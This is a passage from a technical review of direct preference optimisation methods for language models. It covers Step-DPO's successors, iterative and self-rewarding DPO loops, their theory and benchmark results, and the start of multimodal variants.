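Later work uses Step-DPO mainly as a baseline and a source of data. Lin compares against it, TPO extends its dataset, and Full-Step-DPO reuses its problems and two of its SFT models. Surveys treat it as the standard example of step-level DPO. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) credits it with notable improvements on word problems. The survey also notes that DPO gives the model no chance to discover better solutions because it trains on a fixed set of pairs, a weakness that Step-DPO shares.

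*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims that step-aware methods such as Step-Controlled DPO produce more faithful and interpretable reasoning than training on final answers alone. The experiments by Lu and colleagues do not establish this, because they measured accuracy. Their only evidence about the reasoning itself is a few colour-coded solutions.

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) of Stanford, in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, also object that DPO treats a solution with one arithmetic slip like one that is wrong throughout. They have a language model grade whole solutions from 0 to 1, and build preference pairs from the grades. A solution with one slip might get 0.5, and one that is wrong throughout might get 0.2. They report further gains from combining this with step-level supervision. *GPO* concentrates training on critical steps, and its DPO version beat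 plain DPO on all seven reported scores, by about 1 to 7 points.

Much of the work on reasoning has moved to reinforcement learning, and some of it uses the first-error argument too. Methods such as GRPO normally penalize every token of a wrong solution equally. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a process reward model to find the first wrong step and gives partial credit for the steps before it, whereas Step-DPO only avoids penalizing them.

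*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained only on step rewards, often wrote reasoning that was plausible line by line but contradictory overall. Only 22% of its solutions counted as valid reasoning, compared with 60% when one tenth of the reward depended on the final answer. The model is very small, and the experiment used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, but the result supports the decision by Lu and colleagues, and later by Lin, to keep whole solutions in the training data.

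The idea has also spread beyond mathematics. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work on agents, models that carry out long tasks through a series of actions. One such method, CausalFlow, changes individual actions to find which caused a failure, then pairs the faulty action with a corrected one that it has checked. The pairs have the same form as Step-DPO's, but CausalFlow identifies the faulty step by whether changing it changes the outcome, so that step need not be the first error.

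## Iterative variants that train on the model's newest answers

Step-DPO did better when the model corrected its own solutions than when GPT-4 corrected them. But all its preference pairs came from one version of the model, so they become outdated as training changes the model. Iterative DPO collects new pairs from the latest model and trains again, typically for three to six rounds.

### Offline, iterative and online training

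Ordinary DPO is offline, because the whole dataset exists before training begins. The table shows how its relatives differ.

| Method | When the model supplies new answers | What an update uses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Never | Preference pairs |
| Iterative DPO | Between rounds, for thousands of prompts at once | Preference pairs |
| Fully online DPO | At every training step | Preference pairs |
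| PPO | Every batch | A reward for each answer, and a critic |
| GRPO | Every batch | Each answer's score relative to others for the same prompt |

Iterative DPO overlaps with reinforcement learning. In both, the model generates answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the good ones more likely. Iterative DPO generates answers and trains in separate long phases, so the judge does not have to be in memory during training.

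The word "online" also has two meanings. Some papers use it for training on the model's new answers, while *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for training with new human labels. Under the second definition, even PPO with a fixed reward model is offline.

### The loop

Most versions follow the same steps, starting from an SFT model and a set of prompts:

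1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. An outside judge scores them (in self-rewarding training, the model does this itself).
3. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a preference pair. Prompts whose answers are equally good yield no pair.
4. DPO trains the model on the new pairs, sometimes together with those from earlier rounds.
5. The trained model replaces the current one. It may also replace the reference model.
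6. The loop repeats, and a validation set decides which round's model to keep.

The choice of reference model in step 5 changes what the loop optimises. Suppose the judge's reward r stays the same and every round reaches its ideal end point. With the SFT model as a permanent reference, each round aims at the same policy, proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r/β). If each round's model becomes the next reference, the exponential factors multiply, and after T rounds the policy is proportional to

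π_SFT(y|x) · exp( T · r/β )

If the reference model is updated each round, three rounds at β = 0.1 amount to one round at β = 0.033, so the penalty on drift is three times weaker. A gain over offline DPO at the same β may therefore come partly from the weaker penalty. Xiong and colleagues keep the SFT model as the reference because otherwise the estimated reward would come to dominate the final policy.

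### Why fresh answers should help

Reinforcement learning can move a model far from its starting point. Xiong and colleagues cite a run at Anthropic in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25, meaning that the log of the probability ratio averaged more than 25. A log ratio of 25 corresponds to an answer about 70 billion times as probable under the new model as under the old one. A dataset from the old model is unlikely to contain similar answers, so a reward learned from it is unreliable for them.

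The theory makes this more precise. Let J(π) be the goal of RLHF from the original derivation, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the reward learned from the data, and π̂ the best policy for r̂. (In DPO, r̂ is the implicit reward.) The shortfall of π̂ compared with the truly best policy π\* is

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = E_π\*[ r − r̂ ] + E_π̂[ r̂ − r ] − β · KL( π\* ‖ π̂ )

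The second term on the right measures how much r̂ overrates the answers the trained policy writes. Labels on the newest answers reveal that error directly. The first term measures how much r̂ underrates the answers of the best policy, which the current model may never write. The newest answers help reduce this term only if some of them are exploratory.

Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy follows the current reward estimate, and a second one, the "enhancer", generates answers whose reward is uncertain while staying fairly close to the main policy. They prove that this works even without a good initial dataset. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as d²/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many comparisons.

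The proof guarantees only that at least one round produces a good policy, not necessarily the last. The number of rounds it requires grows slightly faster than d, the number of features. Taken literally, the bound requires about 650 rounds for 100 features, but the experiments used three. Nobody knows how to compute the uncertainty for a real language model, so practical versions take the best and worst of several samples. Later theory suggests that the special exploration may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient For RLHF* obtains substantially better guarantees than earlier work, under a more general model of preferences.

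### Xiong and colleagues, and the move to the United States

Work on the paper began at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and its first title, in December 2023, was *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback*. By May 2024, its first page listed the University of Illinois as the first author's institution, along with Salesforce and the Hong Kong university as other affiliations. Under this report's rule, that later version counts as American, though the method originated in Hong Kong.

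In the main experiment, each method used the same number of labels. Offline DPO trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 77,000 comparisons. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 of these and collected another 52,000 over three rounds. Each new comparison paired an answer from the latest model with one from the SFT model. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, labeled the comparisons in place of human judges and also scored the results.

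| Method | Reward, familiar kind of prompt | Reward, unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Multi-step RSO, in the third row, trains its own reward model on the original comparisons, generates new answers from the policy in stages, and uses that reward model to label them. It gained 0.44 points on familiar prompts, compared with 0.52 for iterative DPO, without further labels from UltraRM, the true judge. New answers apparently mattered much more than new UltraRM labels. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) supports this, since a separate preference model classified newly generated answers more accurately than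 DPO's implicit reward did.

GPT-4 preferred iterative DPO's answers to offline DPO's on 42 of 100 familiar prompts, preferred offline DPO's on 13, and rated 45 as ties. For unfamiliar prompts, the paper reports a score of 0.59, but the wins and ties it lists elsewhere give 0.52. Those wins and ties are identical to another method's, which looks like a copying error.

Four of the six original authors continued the work in *RLHF Workflow* (May 2024), whose first page lists only Salesforce and Illinois as affiliations. In it, Dong, Xiong and colleagues turned the method into a public recipe with code, data and models. They trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, kept the SFT model as the reference, and reused pairs from earlier rounds. The table shows win rates, with only the AlpacaEval 2 figures corrected for length.

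| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM as judge | 20.7 | 24.3 |

Dong and colleagues found that iterative DPO clearly beat offline DPO when they used their own reward model. When they used UltraRM in the same training loop, iterative DPO scored below offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. They found that UltraRM has a stronger bias toward long answers than their own model and is weaker at reasoning.

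The clearest evidence that fresh samples help comes from outside language modelling. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, using equal numbers of feedback queries and five random seeds. With 100 queries, the two methods performed about the same. With 1,000, online DPO reached a mean structural similarity of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The test covered only one protein, so it is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be for chat or mathematics.

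### Controlling length across rounds

Iterative training can compound DPO's tendency to lengthen answers, because each round starts from a wordier model. In Xiong and colleagues' main experiment, the average answer grew from 161 tokens in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third, although offline DPO's answers also averaged 241.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a remedy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. (The LD-DPO and TIS-DPO papers have different lead authors named Liu.) Their loss adapts MODPO, with length as the second aim:

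L = −log σ( m + α · ( |y_c| − |y_r| ) )

Here m is DPO's margin, |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and α is 0.02. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1.0. At the start of a round, the pair then gets a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50, as if the model had already partly learned it. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. If it is 200 tokens longer, the weight is only 0.02, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

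Liu and colleagues began with OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round used existing answers and no length penalty. The next two rounds added the penalty and used answers written by the latest model, which also served as the reference. A 34-billion-parameter reward model labelled these answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Preview rose from 17.7% to 29.4%, 42.1% and 50.5% over the three rounds, while answers stayed about as long as GPT-4's. Without the penalty, three rounds gave a win rate of 45.5%, and answers became almost three times as long as GPT-4's. Training for more epochs on the first round's pairs brought no significant gain, which suggests that the later improvement came from the new answers.

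According to the paper's subtitle, its 7B model reaches GPT-4 level, but the paper's other results do not support this. The model scored 20.7% on Arena-Hard, below the 22.1% for one-round DPO. Dong and colleagues list 37.9% for an older GPT-4 and 82.6% for GPT-4 Turbo on the same benchmark. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 73.7% after the first round, then fell to 65.8% over the later rounds, which used the model's own answers and the reward model's judgements.

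### Six rounds with an automatic check

Judging mathematics solutions by their final answers avoids favoring long responses. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), from Meta and New York University, paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, and added an SFT-like term to the loss. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6% before the gains levelled off.

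After DeepSeek's R1 drew attention to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* whether iterative DPO could achieve the same results with less computation. The group, based mainly at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Pengcheng Laboratory, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with heavy mathematical pre-training, and used 8,000 questions from MATH. In each of six rounds, the latest model generated solutions, a check of the final answer marked each one right or wrong, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs.

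The final model, DPO-VP, averaged 48.2% over several mathematics tests. Comparable models trained with reinforcement learning averaged between 43.7% and 48.7%, so iterative DPO was competitive on average. It compared less well on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, even though DPO-VP had trained on MATH questions and would be expected to do well there. DPO-VP scored 74.8%, and of the models trained with reinforcement learning and tested on the full set of benchmarks, only PRIME scored lower.

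Training took less than a day on four A800 chips, a version of Nvidia's A100 made for the Chinese market. On a single chip, it took two days according to the paper's table and about three according to its text. A university group can afford either. The comparison does not hold compute fixed, so it shows that iterative DPO can reach a similar average with little compute, but not that it would outperform reinforcement learning given the same small amount of compute.

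Tu and colleagues found that scores peaked in the sixth round and dipped in the seventh, and that sampling at a higher temperature helped. They concede that DPO "lacks exploration". The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had much of the necessary skill, and the same six rounds might do far less for a model that rarely produces correct solutions to learn from.

### What can go wrong over several rounds

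A fixed judge's errors do more damage with each round, even though the judge itself does not get worse. Each round makes answers that the judge overrates more common in the next set of samples. The guarantees by Xiong and colleagues assume fresh labels from the true preferences, which would correct such errors. Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used one reward model throughout, so those guarantees do not cover their loops.

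Dong and colleagues could raise their model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 44.8%, but its results on academic tests then dropped significantly. They instead released the version that scored 31.3%, after people had looked at answers to randomly chosen prompts. The score also depends on the evaluator, as the same model scored 37.2% with another configuration of the GPT-4 judge.

An automatic check avoids most of this, but it only works for questions with a checkable answer, and it yields fewer pairs as the model's answers become less varied. A question yields a pair only if the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. With eight independent attempts, this happens 99% of the time for a question the model solves half the time, but only 34% of the time for one it solves 95% of the time. Fewer training questions therefore yield pairs as the model improves, and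 questions it always fails never yield any. A higher sampling temperature delays this problem, which fits what Tu and colleagues found.

It is less clear how much variety iterative DPO destroys, because these studies mostly score one answer per prompt. After three rounds, the score of Liu and colleagues' model still rose from 50.5% to 61.6% when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, so its answers had not all become the same. Without the same test on the starting model, we cannot tell whether they had become more alike.

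Gains usually shrink after a few rounds. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024), which builds preference pairs from the steps of a search, reports a 4% improvement after two rounds, then a decline when training used only its preference loss. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) stops training when another round brings no significant improvement. For a larger dataset, it uses about 160,000 prompts per round, because training on the whole dataset at once would make the model's drift harder to limit.

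The loop also takes away some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive. Dong and colleagues needed a good reward model before they could start, and they generated 16 answers for each of 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, or 960,000 answers in all. Liu and colleagues used a judge almost five times the size of the model they trained. Iterative DPO still has a stable loss and needs no critic. That remains useful to a small group, but it is a much weaker advantage over GRPO, which has no critic either.

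### How close iterative DPO is to GRPO

With right-or-wrong rewards, both methods rely on comparing right solutions with wrong ones. If a model writes eight solutions, two right and six wrong, GRPO compares each reward with the group's average of 0.25, so each right solution gets 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before rescaling. Pairing every right solution with every wrong one gives 12 pairs, with each right solution in six and each wrong one in two. If every pair pushes its right solution up and its wrong one down equally, the ratio is also three to one, so the update is the same.

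*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a general version of this for a form of GRPO without clipping, which limits the size of each update. Its conclusion that DPO keeps GRPO's direction of optimisation while avoiding repeated sampling goes too far, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and different weights on the same pairs can add up to a different direction. The two methods also differ in timing, since GRPO draws new solutions for each batch, while iterative DPO keeps using a round's solutions as the policy moves away from them.

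No Chinese group seems to have published an experiment in 2026 comparing the efficiency of iterative DPO and GRPO at equal compute. The closest test is in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026), which gave iterative Step-DPO and GRPO the same pool of prompts and found GRPO less efficient for long reasoning, partly because generating full solutions takes a lot of memory and computation. However, the two methods may not have used equal compute, and GRPO was too resource-intensive for the researchers to apply to larger models. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used similar amounts of data for both methods on four Qwen models, but its DPO was offline.

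*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares three iterative preference methods, none of them GRPO, and also matches them by computing time. For each prompt, one method writes 16 answers and the other two write eight. One of those two offsets the computation it saves on sampling with a second stage of training, and the other makes the most calls to the judge. A fair test against GRPO would require counting sampling, training and judge calls, and tuning GRPO and the method it is compared with equally well.

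## Self-rewarding variants

In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own answers, whereas most of the loops in the previous section use an outside judge. This saves the cost of a separate judge, and the model's judgments can in principle improve as the model does. But the same mistakes may affect both its answers and its judgments.

### Meta's starting point

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University, introduced the method in January 2024. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five. In each round of iterative DPO, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each three times, and the average grades determined the preference pairs. (The lead authors named Yuan and Chen in this section are not those of the RRHF, NCA or SVPO papers.)

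Two rounds of DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 20.4%. The win rates are not adjusted for answer length, which more than doubled. The model improved little at mathematics, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

The model also became a better judge, but mostly before the self-rewarding began. It agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when trained without the grading examples and on 78.7% when trained with them. The two rounds of DPO added only 3 points. Since Yuan and colleagues had kept only grading examples that matched human rankings, most of the improvement came from human labels. The loop also relied on Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints to determine when to stop training.

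### Process-based Self-Rewarding

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) adapted the method to mathematics. The first author is at Nanjing University and did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research Asia. The group argues that the method had given weak results in mathematics because a single grade for a long solution is too coarse and too unreliable. In their test, GPT-4o agreed with people 88% of the time when it compared two steps, and 32% of the time when it graded whole solutions. Part of that difference is due to chance, since two judges who guess will agree far more often when choosing between two options than when grading on a six-point scale.

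The method needs two seed datasets. The first, used to train the model to write numbered steps, contains 28,889 solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 model split these solutions into steps without changing their content.

The second dataset teaches the model to judge steps. Zhang and colleagues first trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate whether a step is correct, using PRM800K, a large set of human labels for single steps. They then ran a tree search over possible solutions and paired the best and worst candidates for the same next step. OpenAI's o1 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and explained each judgment. The researchers kept a pair only if the two judgments agreed with each other and with the Qwen model. This left about 4,200 examples for training and 500 for testing.

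Fine-tuning on both datasets turns the base model, M0, into M1. From then on the model generates its own preference pairs:

1. It writes six candidates for the next step of a solution.
2. It compares them two at a time, and each candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. If the judgments are consistent, the scores run from 5 down to 0.
3. The candidates with the highest and lowest scores become the chosen and rejected steps.
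4. The highest-scoring candidate joins the solution, and the search moves on to the next step. If all six candidates have the same score, the search discards the previous step and goes back to it.

DPO on these pairs, using Step-DPO's step-wise loss, produces M2, and two more rounds produce M3 and M4. The three rounds use only 400, 800 and 1,200 questions.

Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B and compared their method with Meta's version, which grades whole answers. The first four rows of the table give average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The last two rows give how often the process-based model picked the better step in the 500 test pairs.

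| Measure | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 36.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, process-based | 36.1 | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole answers | 48.6 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, process-based | 48.6 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| 7B, judging steps | 57.2 | 92.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| 72B, judging steps | 73.4 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.6 |

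The process-based method's average score rose by more than 4 points from M1 to M4 at both sizes, while whole-answer judging gained 1.2 points at 7B and lost 1.3 at 72B. The average gives the same weight to tests of very different sizes. About four fifths of the 72B model's gain comes from two small competition tests, on which it solved eight more problems out of 70. On MATH, which is much larger, it rose from 75.6% to 76.6%. The 7B result is more reliable because MATH accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.3%.

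The model's judging ability rose sharply with the seed data and then stayed flat. Zhang and colleagues describe a slight fall, then a recovery as the model got better at mathematics, but from M1 onwards the score never changes by more than six of the 500 pairs between rounds. The test measures agreement with o1 and the Qwen judge, which supplied the labels, rather than correctness itself.

The experiment shows that a 7B model can learn to judge steps from a few thousand examples. The group had already trained the Qwen judge but did not also use it in the loop for comparison, so it is unclear whether self-judging is better than an ordinary process reward model.

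During training, the 72B model's solutions on MATH went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, but the average step became 58% longer, so total length hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of better steps, but they also link it to the model's preferences as a judge. If the model favours longer steps, each round moves the method a little closer to comparing whole answers.

### Temporal Self-Rewarding

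A different problem appears in chat training. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), from Peking University, Tsinghua and other institutions, point out that both answers in a pair come from the same improving model, so the worst answer improves along with the best. When they ran Meta's method on Llama-3.1-8B and graded the pairs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine over the rounds.

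If the model represents the chosen and rejected answers almost identically, DPO's upward push on one and downward push on the other nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues express this as a bound:

‖ ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) ‖ ≤ C · ‖ h_c − h_r ‖

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, h_c and h_r are the internal representations of the two answers, and C is a number that depends on the pair. The proof treats text as continuous although it is discrete, so the bound is better read as an intuition than as a theorem about real models. It fits Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO's failures come from pairs with similar representations.

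The remedy is to take the two answers from different points in training. Each round has two phases and uses 5,000 prompts:

1. Anchored rejection. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all 14. The current model's best answer is the chosen one. The rejected one is the worst of the 14, which usually comes from the older model as training proceeds. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
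2. Future-guided choice. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model grades them. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it replaces it. DPO then trains the current model, not the future one, on the upgraded pairs.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the best round of each method.

| Starting model | SFT | Self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding |
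|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.0 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.7 | 25.5 | 30.6 |

The gains are large for the three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and absent for the smallest. At 70B the method gains 3.1 points here, but only 0.8 without the length correction and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. Each round of the temporal version involves two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four of the original to equalise computation. The temporal version may still have used more sampled answers. It needed 210,000 in total, compared with about 140,000 for the original if that also drew seven answers per prompt.

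Most of the benefit comes from the old rejected answers. With anchored rejection alone, Llama-3.1-8B reached 25.7% after four rounds. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 relied on the same principle when they took rejected answers from a much weaker model. However, a pair with a wide gap in quality contains little information about how to improve an answer that is already good.

### DICE: the implicit reward as the judge

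Both Chinese methods prompt the model to write a judgment. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, which needs no judging prompt. DICE starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO and uses that model's implicit reward to rank 16 new answers to each prompt. It comes from Singapore Management University and Sea AI Lab, so it is not a Chinese variant.

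On its own this worked poorly, because the chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a length penalty, set so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long on average. They also take half of the training pairs from the original preference data to stop the model from continually reinforcing its own preferences. Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama-3-8B model. When the same models were instead prompted to judge their own answers, they reached 14.1% and 21.8%. However, Chen and colleagues had not trained them to judge, whereas Yuan and colleagues and both Chinese groups had trained their models to do so.

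The mathematics of DPO suggests a limit to what repeated rounds can add. If the first round reaches its optimum, the implicit reward equals the reward behind that round's preferences, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. A second round that also reaches its optimum has the same effect as halving β in the first, as in any loop with a fixed judge and an updated reference model. It pushes the model further in the same direction without adding information about which answers are good. Any further benefit has to come from the length penalty, the original data, or the way the implicit reward carries over to new answers. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

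### A confident mistake

The main objection to self-rewarding in general is this same limit, that a model cannot learn from its own judgments what it does not already know. In the remainder problem from the Step-DPO paper, for example, the model miscalculated −2505 + 2520 as 30 and answered 6 instead of 3.

Suppose a model makes this slip in 60% of its solutions and solves the other 40% correctly. It repeats the slip when judging, so it scores every solution ending in 6 as 1 and every solution ending in 3 as 0. By the formula for the best policy, each ideal round multiplies the odds of answering 6 by e^(1/β). The table uses β = 1 to keep the change gradual, and each round's model becomes the reference for the next. The last column shows the same training with an automatic answer check instead of the judge.

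| Round | Answers 6, self-judged | Answers 3, self-judged | Answers 3, automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 93% |

At β = 0.1, a single ideal round would reduce the probability of the right answer to about 1 in 33,000. Nothing inside the loop would reveal the problem, since the average score rises every round. The model would also be unlikely to recover, because it would almost always answer 6 and rarely produce a solution ending in 3 for comparison.

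*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the reward is based on the model's own confidence or on a majority vote among its answers. The group, led from Tsinghua, trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. On a set of about 17,000 problems, majority voting at first worked as well as training on the correct answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but did not prevent it.

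These experiments do not cover written judgments, which supports one reply to the objection, that judging can be easier than solving. In the remainder problem, substituting 6 for x gives 4615, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 12, whereas 2104 leaves 4, so 6 is wrong. A model that checks the answer this way will catch an error that it often makes when solving. Self-rewarding can then improve the model's solving with information it had used only for judging. If the model only rereads the faulty sum and finds it plausible, the objection holds.

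Another reply is that models often fail to use what they know. Yuan and colleagues say their method mainly helps the model make better use of existing knowledge. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training on any one of six problems for which the reinforced answer was mostly wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. This reply accepts the objection but makes it less damaging, since models may have a lot of unused ability.

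The judge's quality still limits the results. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with an outside judge of 13 billion parameters, both the original and the temporal method improved clearly. An outside judge of 6 billion parameters did about as well as the 8B model judging itself. Self-judging therefore seems to have no advantage beyond convenience.

### What the convergence proof covers

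Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical reply from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Their model does not write judgments. The reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the model gives it, so each round makes likely answers likelier. The proof assumes that:

- the best policy for each round's objective is one the model can represent;
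- the model's likeliest answer always has a probability of at least c, for every prompt and in every round;
- that answer leads the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability;
- the setting for β is small enough, at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of new pairs in each round.

After T rounds, the share of prompts for which the model gives its likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

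(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

κ₀ measures how diffuse the starting model is. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer, so it equals 10 if that probability is always 10%. Because the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

The formula does not support such a strong conclusion. Because c is the minimum over all rounds, including the start, κ₀ can be at most 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and no number of rounds can reduce the bound by more than half. A diffuse starting model also makes c small, and further rounds do not remove that effect.

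Fu and colleagues prove that self-rewarding makes a model consistent under these conditions, but the "optimal" answer in their proof is the model's own most likely answer. A model that always answers 6 to the remainder problem satisfies the theorem. Whether consistency helps depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right.

### Released models and automatic checks

No major released model appears to have been trained with self-rewarding DPO. Two Chinese models have used self-judging in reinforcement learning instead. The "Self-Rewarding" section of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of judging ability, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 with single judgments and 89.6 with six votes. The report describes a notable benefit from this feedback in subjective evaluations but does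 not measure it separately.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to Moonshot, the model scores its own answers against written criteria on tasks without a checkable result, such as writing a research report. For mathematics and code, *Born To Be Agentic* reports that the rewards came from existing solutions or unit tests.

Both companies kept automatic checks where they could. A unit test gives the same result for the same code however much the model changes, and the model's misconceptions do not affect it. However, it can be incomplete, and it cannot measure whether an essay is clear. A model can judge its own answers on almost any task, but it tends to misjudge the answers it got wrong, and its judging errors can change from round to round.

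Two reinforcement learning methods from October 2026 combine self-critique with rewards for correct answers. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, adds a self-critique score to the reward for a correct final answer. This score is the share of comparisons that a line of reasoning wins against others for the same question, multiplied by a weight α. If a correct answer earns 1 and α is below 1, any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one, regardless of the comparisons.

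*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this separation explicit for software agents. The model's judgments adjust rewards only among attempts with the same test result, by at most 0.15 in the published settings, so a failed attempt can never receive a higher reward than a successful one. In the remainder problem, this rule would let the model choose between two correct solutions but stop it from rewarding the answer 6.

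## Variants for images, video and speech

A model that answers questions about a picture has two inputs, the picture and the question. Developers usually build one by connecting an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors, to an ordinary language model. The derivation of DPO still holds if the prompt x stands for both inputs. But the policy can learn which answer to prefer from the wording alone, without using the picture.

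### Answers that ignore the picture

The typical fault of these models is hallucination, or fluent text about things that are not in the picture. Much of it arises because the models associate certain objects with certain scenes. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examined ten objects common in living rooms. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, had a hallucination rate for these objects of 25.2% across all test pictures, but 41.8% in pictures of living rooms. Models also tend to report a person whenever a picture shows a street.

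Preference training does not necessarily fix this. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, and then repeated the run with every picture removed. The model trained without pictures scored about as well on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination. (The method is American and has nothing to do with Lin's MDPO.)

Their remedy adds a comparison between pictures. Let m be the real picture and m′ a random crop that has lost much of the information. The additional loss is

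L_image = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|m, x) / π_ref(y_c|m, x) ) − β log( π(y_c|m′, x) / π_ref(y_c|m′, x) ) )

Both terms contain the same chosen answer, so its wording alone cannot lower the loss. If training doubles the answer's probability with both the real picture and the crop, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at its starting value of 0.693. The loss falls only if the answer gains more probability with the real picture than with the crop. Another term keeps the chosen answer's implicit reward from going negative.

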